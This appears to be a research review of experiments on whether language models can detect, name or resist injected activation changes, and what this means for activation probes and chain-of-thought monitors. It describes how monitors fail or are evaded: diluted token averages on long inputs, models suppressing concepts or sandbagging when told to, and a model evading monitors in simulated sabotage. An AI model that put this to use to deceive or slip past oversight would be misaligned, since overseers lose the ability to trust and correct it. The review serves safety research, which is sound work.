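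When the sentence is fixed, it matters whether the model can tell what the target is. Ji-An and colleagues' examples made the moral theme plain, and models shifted their readings somewhat. In the instruction experiments, the prompt named the concept, and most models raised it strongly. When models had to find an arbitrary target from their scores, seven of ten showed no control and the other three very little. Explaining the readout helped little, perhaps because most of the explanations describe something like a fixed direction among principal components 200 to 1,000, which gives a model no concept to think about. The best-supported reading is that models can shift a state they can identify from the prompt, but can barely discover an unknown one by trial and error. Even a named target can be hard to move, as the same researchers found when they repeated the test with monitors for deception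 and other concepts.

These limits apply to learning within a single conversation. Human neurofeedback changes the brain over days, and training a model's weights on the score might teach it much more. The three models that showed an effect are all from 2026, while smaller models from the same generations, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B, showed none. Larger and newer models may therefore do better, though three cases are too few to establish a trend.

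The claim about reporting has had less scrutiny. Neither of the two later studies repeated the reporting task, and the original study did not compare the model's reports with an outsider's predictions. Researchers could adapt the cross-model design to make this comparison, by showing a second model the same sentences and labels and asking it to predict the first model's label for a new sentence. If the second model did as well as the first, the task would not require access to the first model's activations. The apparent gap between reporting and control would then be a difference between reading text and changing an internal state.

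## Injection experiments: does a model that notices an outside change also resist it?

In the feedback experiments, a model could often have worked out the right label from the examples in its prompt. Injection experiments prevent this because the prompt doesn't reveal the answer. A researcher adds the direction for a concept such as bread to the model's activations, leaves the prompt unchanged, and asks the model whether it detects anything. The researcher knows what was added, so they can check the model's answer.

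A model might be able to notice an injected change, name it, or undo it. Noticing it means reporting a change more often when there is one than when there isn't, which takes only a rough measure of how unusual the activations are. Naming it means identifying the injected concept. Undoing it means answering the user's question properly despite the change, which requires the model to cancel a change of unknown direction and strength, or recover after it has affected the model's words. A model could easily be able to notice a change without being able to name or undo it.

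### Asking about an injected thought

Lindsey tells a model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. On injection trials, he adds the direction for one of 50 words from just before the question to the end of the answer. A trial counts as a success only if the answer is coherent, claims to detect a thought before mentioning the word, and identifies the concept correctly.

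Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. This figure is probably a little high because it comes from the best of many settings. Lindsey counted false alarms by running the same prompt without an injection. The production models gave none in 100 trials, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

Detection success peaked sharply for injections about two thirds of the way through the network. When Lindsey injected the concept in later layers, the model sometimes mentioned it without reporting an injection, or reported one only after writing the word. In one answer, it denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and then reported an injection. The order matters because a model can infer an injection from its own strange output.

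Models detected injections most often when the concept's vector was multiplied by 2 or 4. They usually missed weaker injections, and with stronger ones the concept dominated the answer. With "dust", for instance, the model claimed to see a speck of dust. Models detected random vectors much less often. Even when these were as long as a concept vector multiplied by 8, Opus 4.1 reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

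### Does the injection just make the model say yes?

Injecting a concept might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. However, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in small open models, a general shift towards yes explains the whole effect.

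*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used stricter controls on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. With 821 concepts, and counting only coherent answers, the detection rate at the best layer for each model was 54% for Qwen and 32% for Llama. Neither model gave a false alarm in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

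But steered models also answered yes to similar questions whose correct answer was no. At many layers, Qwen claimed that another model had received an injection as often as it claimed this of itself. At layer 30, where detection was highest, the strongest injection led it to claim in 29% of trials that it felt it had hands. It also answered yes in 16% of coherent trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

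These rates stayed below the rate for the real question at the same layer, so the models do seem to notice something. The raw detection rates overstate how much they notice, because trials without an injection can't measure the false alarms that an injection causes. The better baseline is how often a model with an injection says yes to a similar question whose correct answer is no.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a different method to test whether an injection works only by pushing the model along a single "yes" direction. If it did, a push and its exact opposite could not both lead to detection. The paper's main model, Gemma 3 27B, detected about 39% of injections with no false alarms. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected both the difference and its opposite. Gemma detected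 both injections in 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% for pairs of concepts it detected poorly.

They also found part of the mechanism. In the layers just after the injection, many features each respond to pushes in a particular direction. Together, they switch off later "gate" features, which normally promote the answer "No". When the researchers set the gate features back to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

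The gates are much weaker in the base model, before chat training. That model reported an injection in about 42% of trials without one and 40% to 42% of trials with one, so its reports were no better than chance. In OLMo, another model family, the ability to detect injections first appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

### Sensitivity or willingness to report?

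Chat training also teaches models to deny having thoughts, which may hide some of their ability to detect injections. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from Gemma and used a weaker injection, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

This may reflect only a change in Gemma's threshold for reporting an injection, with no change in its sensitivity. If Gemma's internal signal is normally distributed with the same spread in both conditions, 63.8% detection and 7.3% false alarms correspond to a d′ of 1.81. With the same d′ and a stricter threshold that catches 10.8% of injections, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.1%, so a test with a few hundred trials would usually produce no false alarms.

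How often a model detects a change also depends on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) used a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and stopped steering before the model wrote anything. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, detection in that study rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work. A low detection rate is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information about the change.

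### Noticing without naming

Models are much worse at naming what was added. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, no more than 14% of coherent answers at any layer named the right concept. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, rather than words related to the concept. We would expect related guesses, such as "cake" for "bread", if the models had partial access to the content.

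A model may name the injected concept correctly without having noticed the injection. Steering towards bread makes a model more likely to write "bread", so a model that has already written "I detect a thought about" may complete the sentence with "bread" because of the steering alone. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering Qwen at the end of the prompt. Detection barely changed, but correct mentions fell sharply for injections at layer 50 or later. Correct mentions did not fall significantly for injections at layers 20 to 40, so some information about the concept must have remained in the activations from the prompt.

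In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text, reported 61% of concept injections and 9% of random ones, and reported none when there was no injection. But it named the concept in only 3.3% of trials. The same steering produced the concept in 8.7% of trials when the prompt didn't mention injected thoughts and just asked for the first word that came to mind. Gemma 3 27B was the exception. It named concepts more often when asked about its thoughts than under steering alone, so it may be able to do more than repeat the word it has been steered towards.

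Results from Gemma's internal features also separate detecting an injected thought from naming it. The researchers began Gemma's answer with a claim to detect a thought, then let Gemma complete the name. Restoring the gate features removed most of the detection, but lowered correct naming in this test only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

### Training models to report steering

Ordinary chat models may be bad at noticing injections because nothing in their training rewards it. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models to notice injections, using 500 concepts and a small set of added weights. The training examples also included random vectors and runs without an injection, for which the correct answer was that there was no injected thought. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts.

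The last two columns of the table come from a separate test of resistance, in which the researchers steered five of the models towards a particular wrong answer to each of 150 factual questions.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Correct name after | Steered to the wrong answer before | Steered to the wrong answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
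| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

The best model detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% correctly. None of the seven models gave a false alarm in the main test's 125 trials without an injection. In a further test on Gemma that varied the token, the false alarm rate was between 4% and 6%, so the true rate is probably not zero.

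These models learned to detect only some kinds of change. Gemma detected new vectors well if they pointed in roughly the same direction as a difference in means, as the weights of some probes did. It detected 1% of vectors from principal component analysis and no random directions, although all the vectors had the same length. This is unsurprising, since training had taught the models to answer no to random vectors.

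Rivera and Africa explain why detection should be learnable with the same mathematics as the best linear probe. For a push of strength α along a vector v, the signal available to an ideal linear detector is

signal = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where Σ is the covariance of ordinary activations. The signal doubles when the strength doubles. They cite a sharp rise in Gemma's detection as support, from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. But the rise is too sharp for this formula. A linear detector with a fixed threshold that caught 56% and 94% at the two higher strengths would catch about 29% at 0.5. Gemma probably uses some nonlinear step as well.

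### Detection did not bring resistance

All five models in the resistance test gave the targeted wrong answer more often after detection training. The increase ranged from 4 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B to 25 for Gemma. Qwen 2.5 32B detected more injections than Gemma, but its increase was only 14 points. Rivera and Africa are therefore mistaken to suggest that better detection may go with greater susceptibility, which they base on the claim that Gemma had both the largest increase and the strongest detection.

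The comparison also exaggerates how well the original models resisted. At high injection strengths they often wrote nonsense, which doesn't count as the targeted wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's responses were incoherent. The trained version stayed fluent, so it had more chances to give the targeted wrong answer. The share of answers that stayed correct would be a better measure of resistance.

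A second test steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards complying with harmful requests. At the highest strength, the trained version complied with 55% of 100 requests and the original with 19%. Without steering, the trained version already complied with 23%, compared with 1% for the original, so much of the difference under steering comes from the trained version's weaker refusals. Whether training also made steering more effective depends on how the effect is measured. Steering added 32 percentage points in the trained version and 18 in the original, but it multiplied the odds of compliance by only about 4 in the trained version and by about 23 in the original.

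Detection training also damaged other abilities. Gemma's score on a school mathematics test fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The results show that detection training didn't produce resistance. To find out whether learning to detect steering makes a model easier to steer, researchers would need to compare these models with models given the same amount of training on an unrelated task.

Rivera and Africa give a plausible reason why noticing an injection doesn't lead to resisting it. They infer that the signal reaches the verbal report but doesn't feed back to cancel the injected change. Nothing in the training rewarded the models for cancelling it. In Gemma, the changes caused by different concepts gradually turn towards a shared direction over the remaining layers, and this direction leads to the words "I detect". Adding the predicted final change directly near the end of the network made a report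 just as likely as a normal injection did.

### When a steered model restarts its answer

Some models recover from steering without being trained to. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday subjects while strengthening an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature at every token. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then said it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability, even though the steering continued.

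A judge model split each response into attempts wherever the tested model openly restarted, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and in 3.8% the last attempt scored higher than the first. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved in this way in fewer than 1% of responses. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so steering caused the restarts.

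Steering could have caused the restarts indirectly, by making the model write something irrelevant that it then read. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by giving the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered responses to the same model, without steering, as the start of its own answer. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's.

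The off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, even without any information about the push. The steered model may still use more than the text, but the push evidently makes restarts less likely and less successful. The restarts are thus hard to count as evidence that the model notices a change in its activations.

McKenzie and colleagues argue that the model's behavior after a restart is harder to explain. Once the model has written a few sensible sentences, those sentences should help it stay on topic. To measure this effect, they gave the steered model an on-topic opening of the same length as the corrected part of a response and scored only what it wrote next.

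| Text under steering | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer with no on-topic opening | 8.7 |
| Continuation after an on-topic opening | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after a restart | 54.5 |

The opening raised the score by about 22 points, and the model's own restart scored 46 points higher than the answer with no opening. The paper concludes that on-topic text explains only about half of the recovery. Possible explanations for the rest include the better context that the model's own corrective words provide and some internal process that counteracts the push.

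Selection could also explain part of the difference between the second and third scores. By the paper's definition, the episodes in this comparison are cases in which the restart improved the answer, so the third score would come from responses picked because they had gone well, while the second includes continuations that went badly. Including unsuccessful restarts would make the comparison fairer.

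Other results fit the view that the model is responding to irrelevant text. The researchers found 26 features whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs of questions and answers. When they switched these features off, successful restarts fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features had no such effect. A prompt telling the model to stop if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, but did not make a restart more likely to improve the answer.

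The measure misses any recovery that the model's output doesn't mention. In the earlier steering experiments, some edits faded within a few layers, and this fading might undo part of a change without the model being able to report it. So a model may still resist some steering even if it never restarts. It may also report every injection without resisting any of them.

### From injected states to ordinary ones

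Injection experiments give good evidence about what causes a model's reports. If a model reports a thought more often when the only difference is an outside change to its activations, that change caused the increase. The experiments with natural states could not show this as clearly.

However, an injected state may be unlike anything that occurs in normal use. The successful injections were several times as large as the difference they were based on, and no prompt may be able to produce exactly the same state. The model may be detecting that something is out of place rather than identifying a concept, and its many guesses of "apple" also suggest this. An ordinary thought about bread would not be out of place in a conversation about bread. Success or failure at detecting injections may therefore not show whether a model can report its ordinary states accurately.

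Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to normal use. He showed a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and replaced the reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, and the model usually called it an accident. But if he had injected the concept of "bread" into the activations for the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 more often claimed that it had meant to say the word. Injecting the concept after the reply didn't have this effect.

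The model's usual denial here doesn't depend on injection, which is used only to show what the denial does depend on. Opus 4.1 seems to compare the word with something in its earlier activations, perhaps a prediction of its own reply. The best layer for this was just over halfway through the network, earlier than the best layer for reporting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms. If so, success at one is only weak evidence of success at the other.

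The restarts raise a similar problem for resistance. A paragraph about body positions is an obvious mistake in an answer about probability, so the model can correct it by reading what it wrote. But steering a model towards dishonesty or towards complying with a harmful request can produce text that fits the conversation. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering of that kind, and Rivera and Africa's one such test found no resistance. A deceptive plan that arises naturally from a prompt would also fit its context, so a mechanism that responds to mismatches would probably miss it.

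## What the results mean for monitoring activations

AI developers already use activation probes to catch users who want help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Such a monitor only has to detect a state, so it can be useful even if the direction it reads can't be used to steer the model. But if what the probe measures plays no part in producing a behaviour, the reading can change while the behaviour stays the same, which can make the monitor wrong.

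### Probes in deployed systems

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A second language model could check every request instead, but one as capable as the first might double the cost of the service. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost, because it uses activations the model already computes. The best probes were about as accurate as classifiers built by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google DeepMind has since used the findings to deploy probes in the public version of Gemini.

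Combining the probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a lower error rate than using either alone, although the error bars were wide. The combined system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as an attack if it is above an upper threshold. It sends only the requests with scores in between, about 8% of the total, to Flash.

Probes trained on short requests did badly on long ones. A common design scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose harmful tokens score 5, harmless ones score −1, and the probe flags any average above zero. A request with 20 harmful and 30 harmless tokens averages 1.4, so the probe flags it. If the same 20 harmful tokens appear in a document of 10,000 tokens, the average is −0.99 and the probe misses them. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long requests with probes that use the highest token scores,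 which in this example would be 5 in both cases. But in a longer text, more harmless tokens can score high by accident.

The probes needed varied training data as well as a suitable design. Even with both, they did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who kept adapting to the defence.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. It combines activation probes with a classifier that needs more compute and runs only on flagged content. Another part of the system evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because a harmful answer can look harmless on its own.

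OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the activations of two of the three GPT-5.6 models while they write. If the readings suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text going to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system then blocks the answer or resumes sending it. On deliberately difficult examples, the whole chain of checks caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. These figures don't measure how much the activation classifiers contributed.

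The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity requests in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix those the institute reported, but the institute expects to find more.

All these safeguards are aimed at users. To look for misconduct by the model itself, OpenAI relies on the model's written reasoning, according to the same system card.

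### What a flag can do without control

When a probe flags an exchange, the system can decline to answer, send the exchange to a reviewer, or halt an agent before its next action. None of these actions requires changing the model's activations, so the failed attempts to correct trivia answers by steering are not evidence against using a probe as an alarm.

But flagging an output doesn't fix it. Blocking a user's question leaves them without an answer, and halting an agent doesn't undo what it has already done.

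The value of a flag also depends on how the system responds to it. Suppose 1,000 out of a million exchanges are harmful, and a probe flags 90% of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. That produces 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so blocking every flagged exchange would mostly block harmless users. If a second check confirms 90% of the correct flags and only 2% of the false ones, the system blocks 810 harmful exchanges and about 200 harmless ones, and the second check runs on only 1.1% of the traffic. The second check may do worse if it is another classifier, because it may wrongly flag the same harmless exchanges as the probe for the same reason.

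A second check also allows a looser threshold on the probe. For instance, the *AgentDecept* probe for false claims missed most cases at a false-positive rate of 1% but none at 5%. An operator who can recheck 5% of turns would catch many more false claims with the same probe.

### When the data or the model change

A probe can detect a behaviour through something that only correlates with it. For example, a probe for made-up answers that relies on odd spelling may miss an invented treaty named after a real town, even though the model makes up an answer about it just as readily. Testing the probe on other oddly spelled names would not reveal this weakness.

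*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a related problem can invert a probe's output. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On every ally trial, the true bit and the required answer are the same, so if a probe is trained only on ally trials, its training data can't show which of the two it detects.

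Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every test trial. At the last layer, a probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. The required answer on rival trials is always the opposite of the truth, so the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth on the same activations.

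Two labels coincided in the first probe's training data, so the probe may have tracked the answer the model was about to give. Its AUROC near zero isn't evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth, because the truth was still easy to read. The experiment also doesn't show that the probe was detecting something the model doesn't use.

The second probe had both labelled lies and about twice as many examples, so it's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The bit was in the prompt, so this probe may just have detected a copy of it.

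Some probes trained on ally trials did not fail in this way. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, such probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. So an operator who has only honest examples can't tell in advance whether a probe will keep working when the model starts to lie.

Retraining the probe for each new condition can also give misleading results. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 versions of a system prompt without changing the model's weights. Probes retrained for each version had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, while one probe trained on a separate reference prompt stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, both probes were perfect on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

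However, a fixed probe isn't always better. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers instead of reading it in the prompt, a probe trained on the original game fell to 0.282, while a retrained probe reached 1.000.

The same experiments include another case in which the better detector gave less control. Jayabahu steered a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, and measured how often it told them the truth when the bit was 1. Steering along the better detector at layer 32 moved this rate between 37% and 52%, while steering along the worse one moved it between 16% and 93%. Better detection therefore doesn't always bring better steering, even with the same activations and task. The result doesn't show which direction the model uses to represent the truth, because the steering may only have favoured the answer "1".

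Probes may also rely heavily on the surrounding text. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* used monitors that scored deception and five other properties from 0 to 100. Over a conversation, the scores for one repeated sentence drifted by tens of points, whether the model saw its real scores or random ones. The researchers link this drift to earlier findings that probes rely on textual patterns and transfer poorly to unfamiliar text. Whatever the cause, a drift this large could push an unchanged sentence across an alarm threshold.

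Changes to the model's weights raise the same concern. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. Jayabahu cites a study of four models in which deception probes averaged an AUROC of only 0.376 on unfamiliar data after the models had further training that didn't target the probes. Coinciding labels could produce a score below 0.5, but Jayabahu doesn't claim that they did in this study.

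### Testing whether the model uses the signal

An operator could try to find out in advance whether a probe reads something the behaviour depends on. Successful steering is only limited evidence of this, so an independent researcher proposed a further test in an online post. The test is to remove the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction and measure whether the behaviour becomes less common.

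The post covers refusal and sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with the user. In Llama 3, removing either the difference in means or the logistic regression direction reduced refusals, but only removing the difference in means affected sycophancy. In Gemma 2, removing the logistic regression direction reduced refusals, while removing the difference in means raised them by 3 percentage points. In Mistral 7B, removing the difference in means failed, and removing the logistic regression direction failed at three of four training checkpoints.

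This work is informal and needs independent confirmation. According to the post, every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but the post's table gives 0.49 for one of them. The post also proposes a rule for choosing between two versions of the difference in means, with an alarm if the chosen direction fails the removal test. The rule found all 17 directions that worked and raised an alarm in the other five cases. But the researcher chose the rule's threshold using the same 22 cases, and the alarm by definition goes off when the removal test fails, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rule would work on new models.

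The test can also give a false negative. According to the post, later layers may restore the signal after someone removes it, and the behaviour would then continue even though the model uses the signal.

A probe that fails the test can still be a useful detector, since a correlate of the behaviour can be a good warning sign. But the failure suggests that the probe's reading could drop while the behaviour continues. An operator might therefore check that probe more often on new data, or add another monitor that reads something different.

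### Can models lower a monitor's reading?

Several groups have tested whether models can do this when told to. Kowalski and colleagues applied four kinds of monitor to their copying task, in which the prompt tells a model to raise or suppress a concept such as bread. The monitors used only activations from the copied sentence. They were linear probes, the Jacobian lens, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), and a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words.

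| Monitor | Models | When the model raises the concept | When the model suppresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, with 1% false positives | 9 | Caught nearly always, except in the two newest architectures | Caught in 5% to 21% of trials |
| Jacobian lens, top ten words | 13 | Caught in 76% to 99% of trials in nine models | Caught in fewer than 10% of trials in 11 models |
| Activation oracle | A smaller set | Confidence above its baseline | Confidence at or near its baseline |
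| Natural language autoencoder | Gemma 3 27B | Named in 32% of trials | Named in none of 500 trials |

The last row is weak evidence of evasion, because this monitor missed most of the raised concepts too. The lens also detected raised concepts poorly in the Gemma 4 models and GPT-OSS 20B.

The probe results are more informative. The probes detected suppressed concepts in 5% to 21% of cases. They would have detected about 1% if suppression had made a concept as hard to detect as one the prompt never mentions, so some trace usually remained. If readings are normally distributed with equal spread in both cases, these rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.7 to 1.5 and an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.86. The true values may be a little lower, because the researchers chose the layer where each concept was easiest to detect.

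The replication in 14 open models also tested a deception probe, though only on Qwen3 14B and 32B. The models were told to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by answering questions about hazardous knowledge wrongly and ordinary questions normally. When they were also told to lower the probe's reading, the probe still did about as well as before or better at every layer tested. The models kept underperforming on 88% to 96% of the hazardous questions, so the probe's success wasn't just due to the models becoming honest.

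This test is closer to the situation that worries safety researchers, but the probe may have been detecting the instruction to deceive instead of the deception itself. The probe was trained to distinguish models told to be honest from models told to be deceptive, and an instruction to deceive was present throughout the sandbagging test. Jayabahu makes a similar point, having found that probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions could distinguish the instructions even when the answer text gave no information about the bit.

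The cross-model neurofeedback study gave eight models with 9 to 32 billion parameters repeated feedback from six monitors. The monitors' AUROCs on new data ranged from 0.71 for deceptiveness to 0.97. Each model repeated sentences that a monitor had flagged and tried to raise or lower the monitor's score, as instructed. Averaged over the six monitors, no model lowered the score when told to. Only Qwen3.5 27B had a higher score when told to raise it than when told to lower it. The difference was about one point out of 100 and came from raising the score. Three other models had lower scores when told to raise them than when told to lower them, by up to one point.

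The researchers then let the models reason in writing before repeating the sentence. No model showed a lasting difference in the right direction. This version was less precise, with confidence intervals several points wide, so there could still be a small effect. On the truthfulness monitor alone, Qwen3.5 27B showed a lasting difference when it wasn't told what the score measured. But they tested many combinations of model, monitor and prompt, so one or two could easily look successful by chance.

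### Hidden, or simply absent?

Kowalski and colleagues conclude that models can hide a concept from monitors, but the other two tests showed no successful hiding. These results are easier to reconcile when we consider why the monitor's reading would be high.

In the copying task, bread comes up only because the prompt mentions it, and the model doesn't need the concept to copy the sentence. If the model represents bread no more than it would without the mention, the concept is absent and a monitor that reports no bread is correct. The concept could also be present along a direction that the monitors don't read, and the test can't distinguish these possibilities. The lens, the oracle and the autoencoder can detect more than one direction and also mostly found nothing, which makes absence somewhat more likely.

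In the feedback experiments, the flagged sentence itself raises the reading. To lower the score for a false statement, the model would have to process the statement as if it were true while the false words were still in its context. This seems harder than not bringing up bread. It fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that telling a model to imagine some code was in another language hardly changed how the model represented the code.

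In the sandbagging test, the behaviour probably depends on the state. A model that gives wrong answers only to certain questions has to represent which questions those are and how it will answer them. Lowering the monitor's reading might also stop the sandbagging if the monitor reads that information. But if it reads a correlate that the model doesn't use, the model might be able to change the reading and still sandbag.

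A monitor can detect a behaviour from a direction that has little effect on it, but the reading could then fall while the behaviour continues. This matters mainly if models can shift the reading themselves. Tests so far suggest that models can return a concept they aren't using to roughly its normal level, but provide no good evidence that they can lower the reading of a state they need while still acting on it. However, training can make monitors less reliable, so results from ordinary models don't show the limit of what all models can do.

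### Control over written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can monitor this text as well as activations. Researchers have tested whether models can control their chain of thought, and Kowalski and colleagues designed their benchmark as a counterpart that tests control of activations.

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (Chen et al., 2026) introduced the main test, CoT-Control. OpenAI describes it as a suite of more than 13,000 tasks, each of which pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write it in lowercase. The model succeeds if its reasoning follows the instruction. A low score is good for monitoring, because a model that can't control simple features of its reasoning probably can't disguise the content either.

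OpenAI reports these scores by the length of the reasoning, because longer reasoning is harder to control. At about 5,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instruction in 1.3% of cases. The rates for two earlier models, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, were 0.7% and 0.4%. In its own tests, the UK AI Security Institute found that Sol had some control over its reasoning, but found no evidence that this made monitoring the reasoning invalid. It also found that monitors with access only to Sol's actions were much less reliable than monitors with access to its reasoning.

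This changed with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI states in Astra's system card that the model controls its chain of thought better than Sol does and is harder to monitor. Forkast, a news outlet, reports that chain-of-thought controllability rose from 16.1% in Sol to 60.9% in Astra. These figures aren't comparable with the 1.3% in the earlier system card, which covers only reasoning of a certain length. The rise of almost 45 points would still be large if both of Forkast's figures come from the same measure.

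Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to avoid detection in OpenAI's adversarial tests, it could underperform on evaluations undetected by the monitors, and it sometimes evaded them during simulated sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in apparently unrelated text, and in broader evaluations Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. The tests therefore show that Astra can evade monitors when told to, which doesn't mean it tends to do so.

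Models' control over their written reasoning seems to be developing differently from their control over their activations. Control over written reasoning increased from Sol to Astra, while newer models often scored lower on the activation benchmark. Nobody has published both measures for the same frontier models, but there are good reasons to expect them to differ. Models learn during training to choose words that satisfy instructions, so more capable models should be better at shaping their written reasoning. They don't write their activations, and ordinary training doesn't directly reward particular probe readings.

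This makes activation monitors more attractive as a backup when written reasoning becomes less reliable, but it doesn't show that they would have caught Astra where the other monitors failed. Forkast also reports that Astra does some of its reasoning through repeated internal computation that leaves less readable traces. If that is right, more of what monitors look for may be in the activations, but probes developed for ordinary transformers might need substantial changes to find it.

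### How serious is the threat?

Kowalski and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure how well each new generation of models can control its activations, as they already do with dangerous capabilities. They regard their results as a lower bound on this ability, because they did not search for better prompts or train the models to control their activations. They would treat precise timing, or control over a single layer, as signs that current monitors were no longer adequate for a model.

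Even a modest ability to control internal states could matter when the monitor's threshold is strict, and real systems often require a false-positive rate far below 1%. In the earlier example with a d′ of 3, lowering the reading by half a standard deviation made the monitor miss about a quarter of the cases it would otherwise have caught at a 1% false-positive rate. At 0.1%, the same shift would cut detection from 46% to 28%, a loss of about two fifths.

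There is also a good case that the present threat is small. The successful evasions involved harmless concepts and standard monitors that had not been trained on attempts to evade them. The prompt openly told the model to suppress the concept, so anyone who read the transcript would have noticed. Models failed to lower the readings of monitors for deception and other safety-related properties. For probes that detect harmful requests from users, a much better-documented danger is a user who keeps rewording the request until it gets through.

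The two main studies disagree about what their results imply for the worst case. Kowalski and colleagues treat theirs as a lower bound on what models can do. The cross-model study suggests that neurofeedback helps to estimate an upper bound, because showing the model its score at every turn makes evasion artificially easy. No model lowered the scores even with this help, which would be reassuring if feedback helped models much, but it doesn't seem to. In the copying task, a single instruction without feedback moved readings far more than many turns of feedback did in the fixed-sentence experiments. The tasks differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives reason to doubt that feedback shows the most a model can do.

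The models tested also limit what we can conclude. The replication tested its deception probe on two models from 2025, and the feedback experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Kowalski and colleagues tested much larger open models, but only with harmless concepts. No comparable public results exist for the most capable commercial models.

On present evidence, changes in data are a bigger practical problem for activation monitors than deliberate control by the model. Long inputs and unfamiliar conversations have already made probes fail without any attempt at evasion. Regular testing for deliberate control is still worthwhile, and it costs little compared with training a new model. Control over written reasoning was very limited in one model and much greater in its successor, so a low score for control over activations in one generation may be a poor guide to the next.

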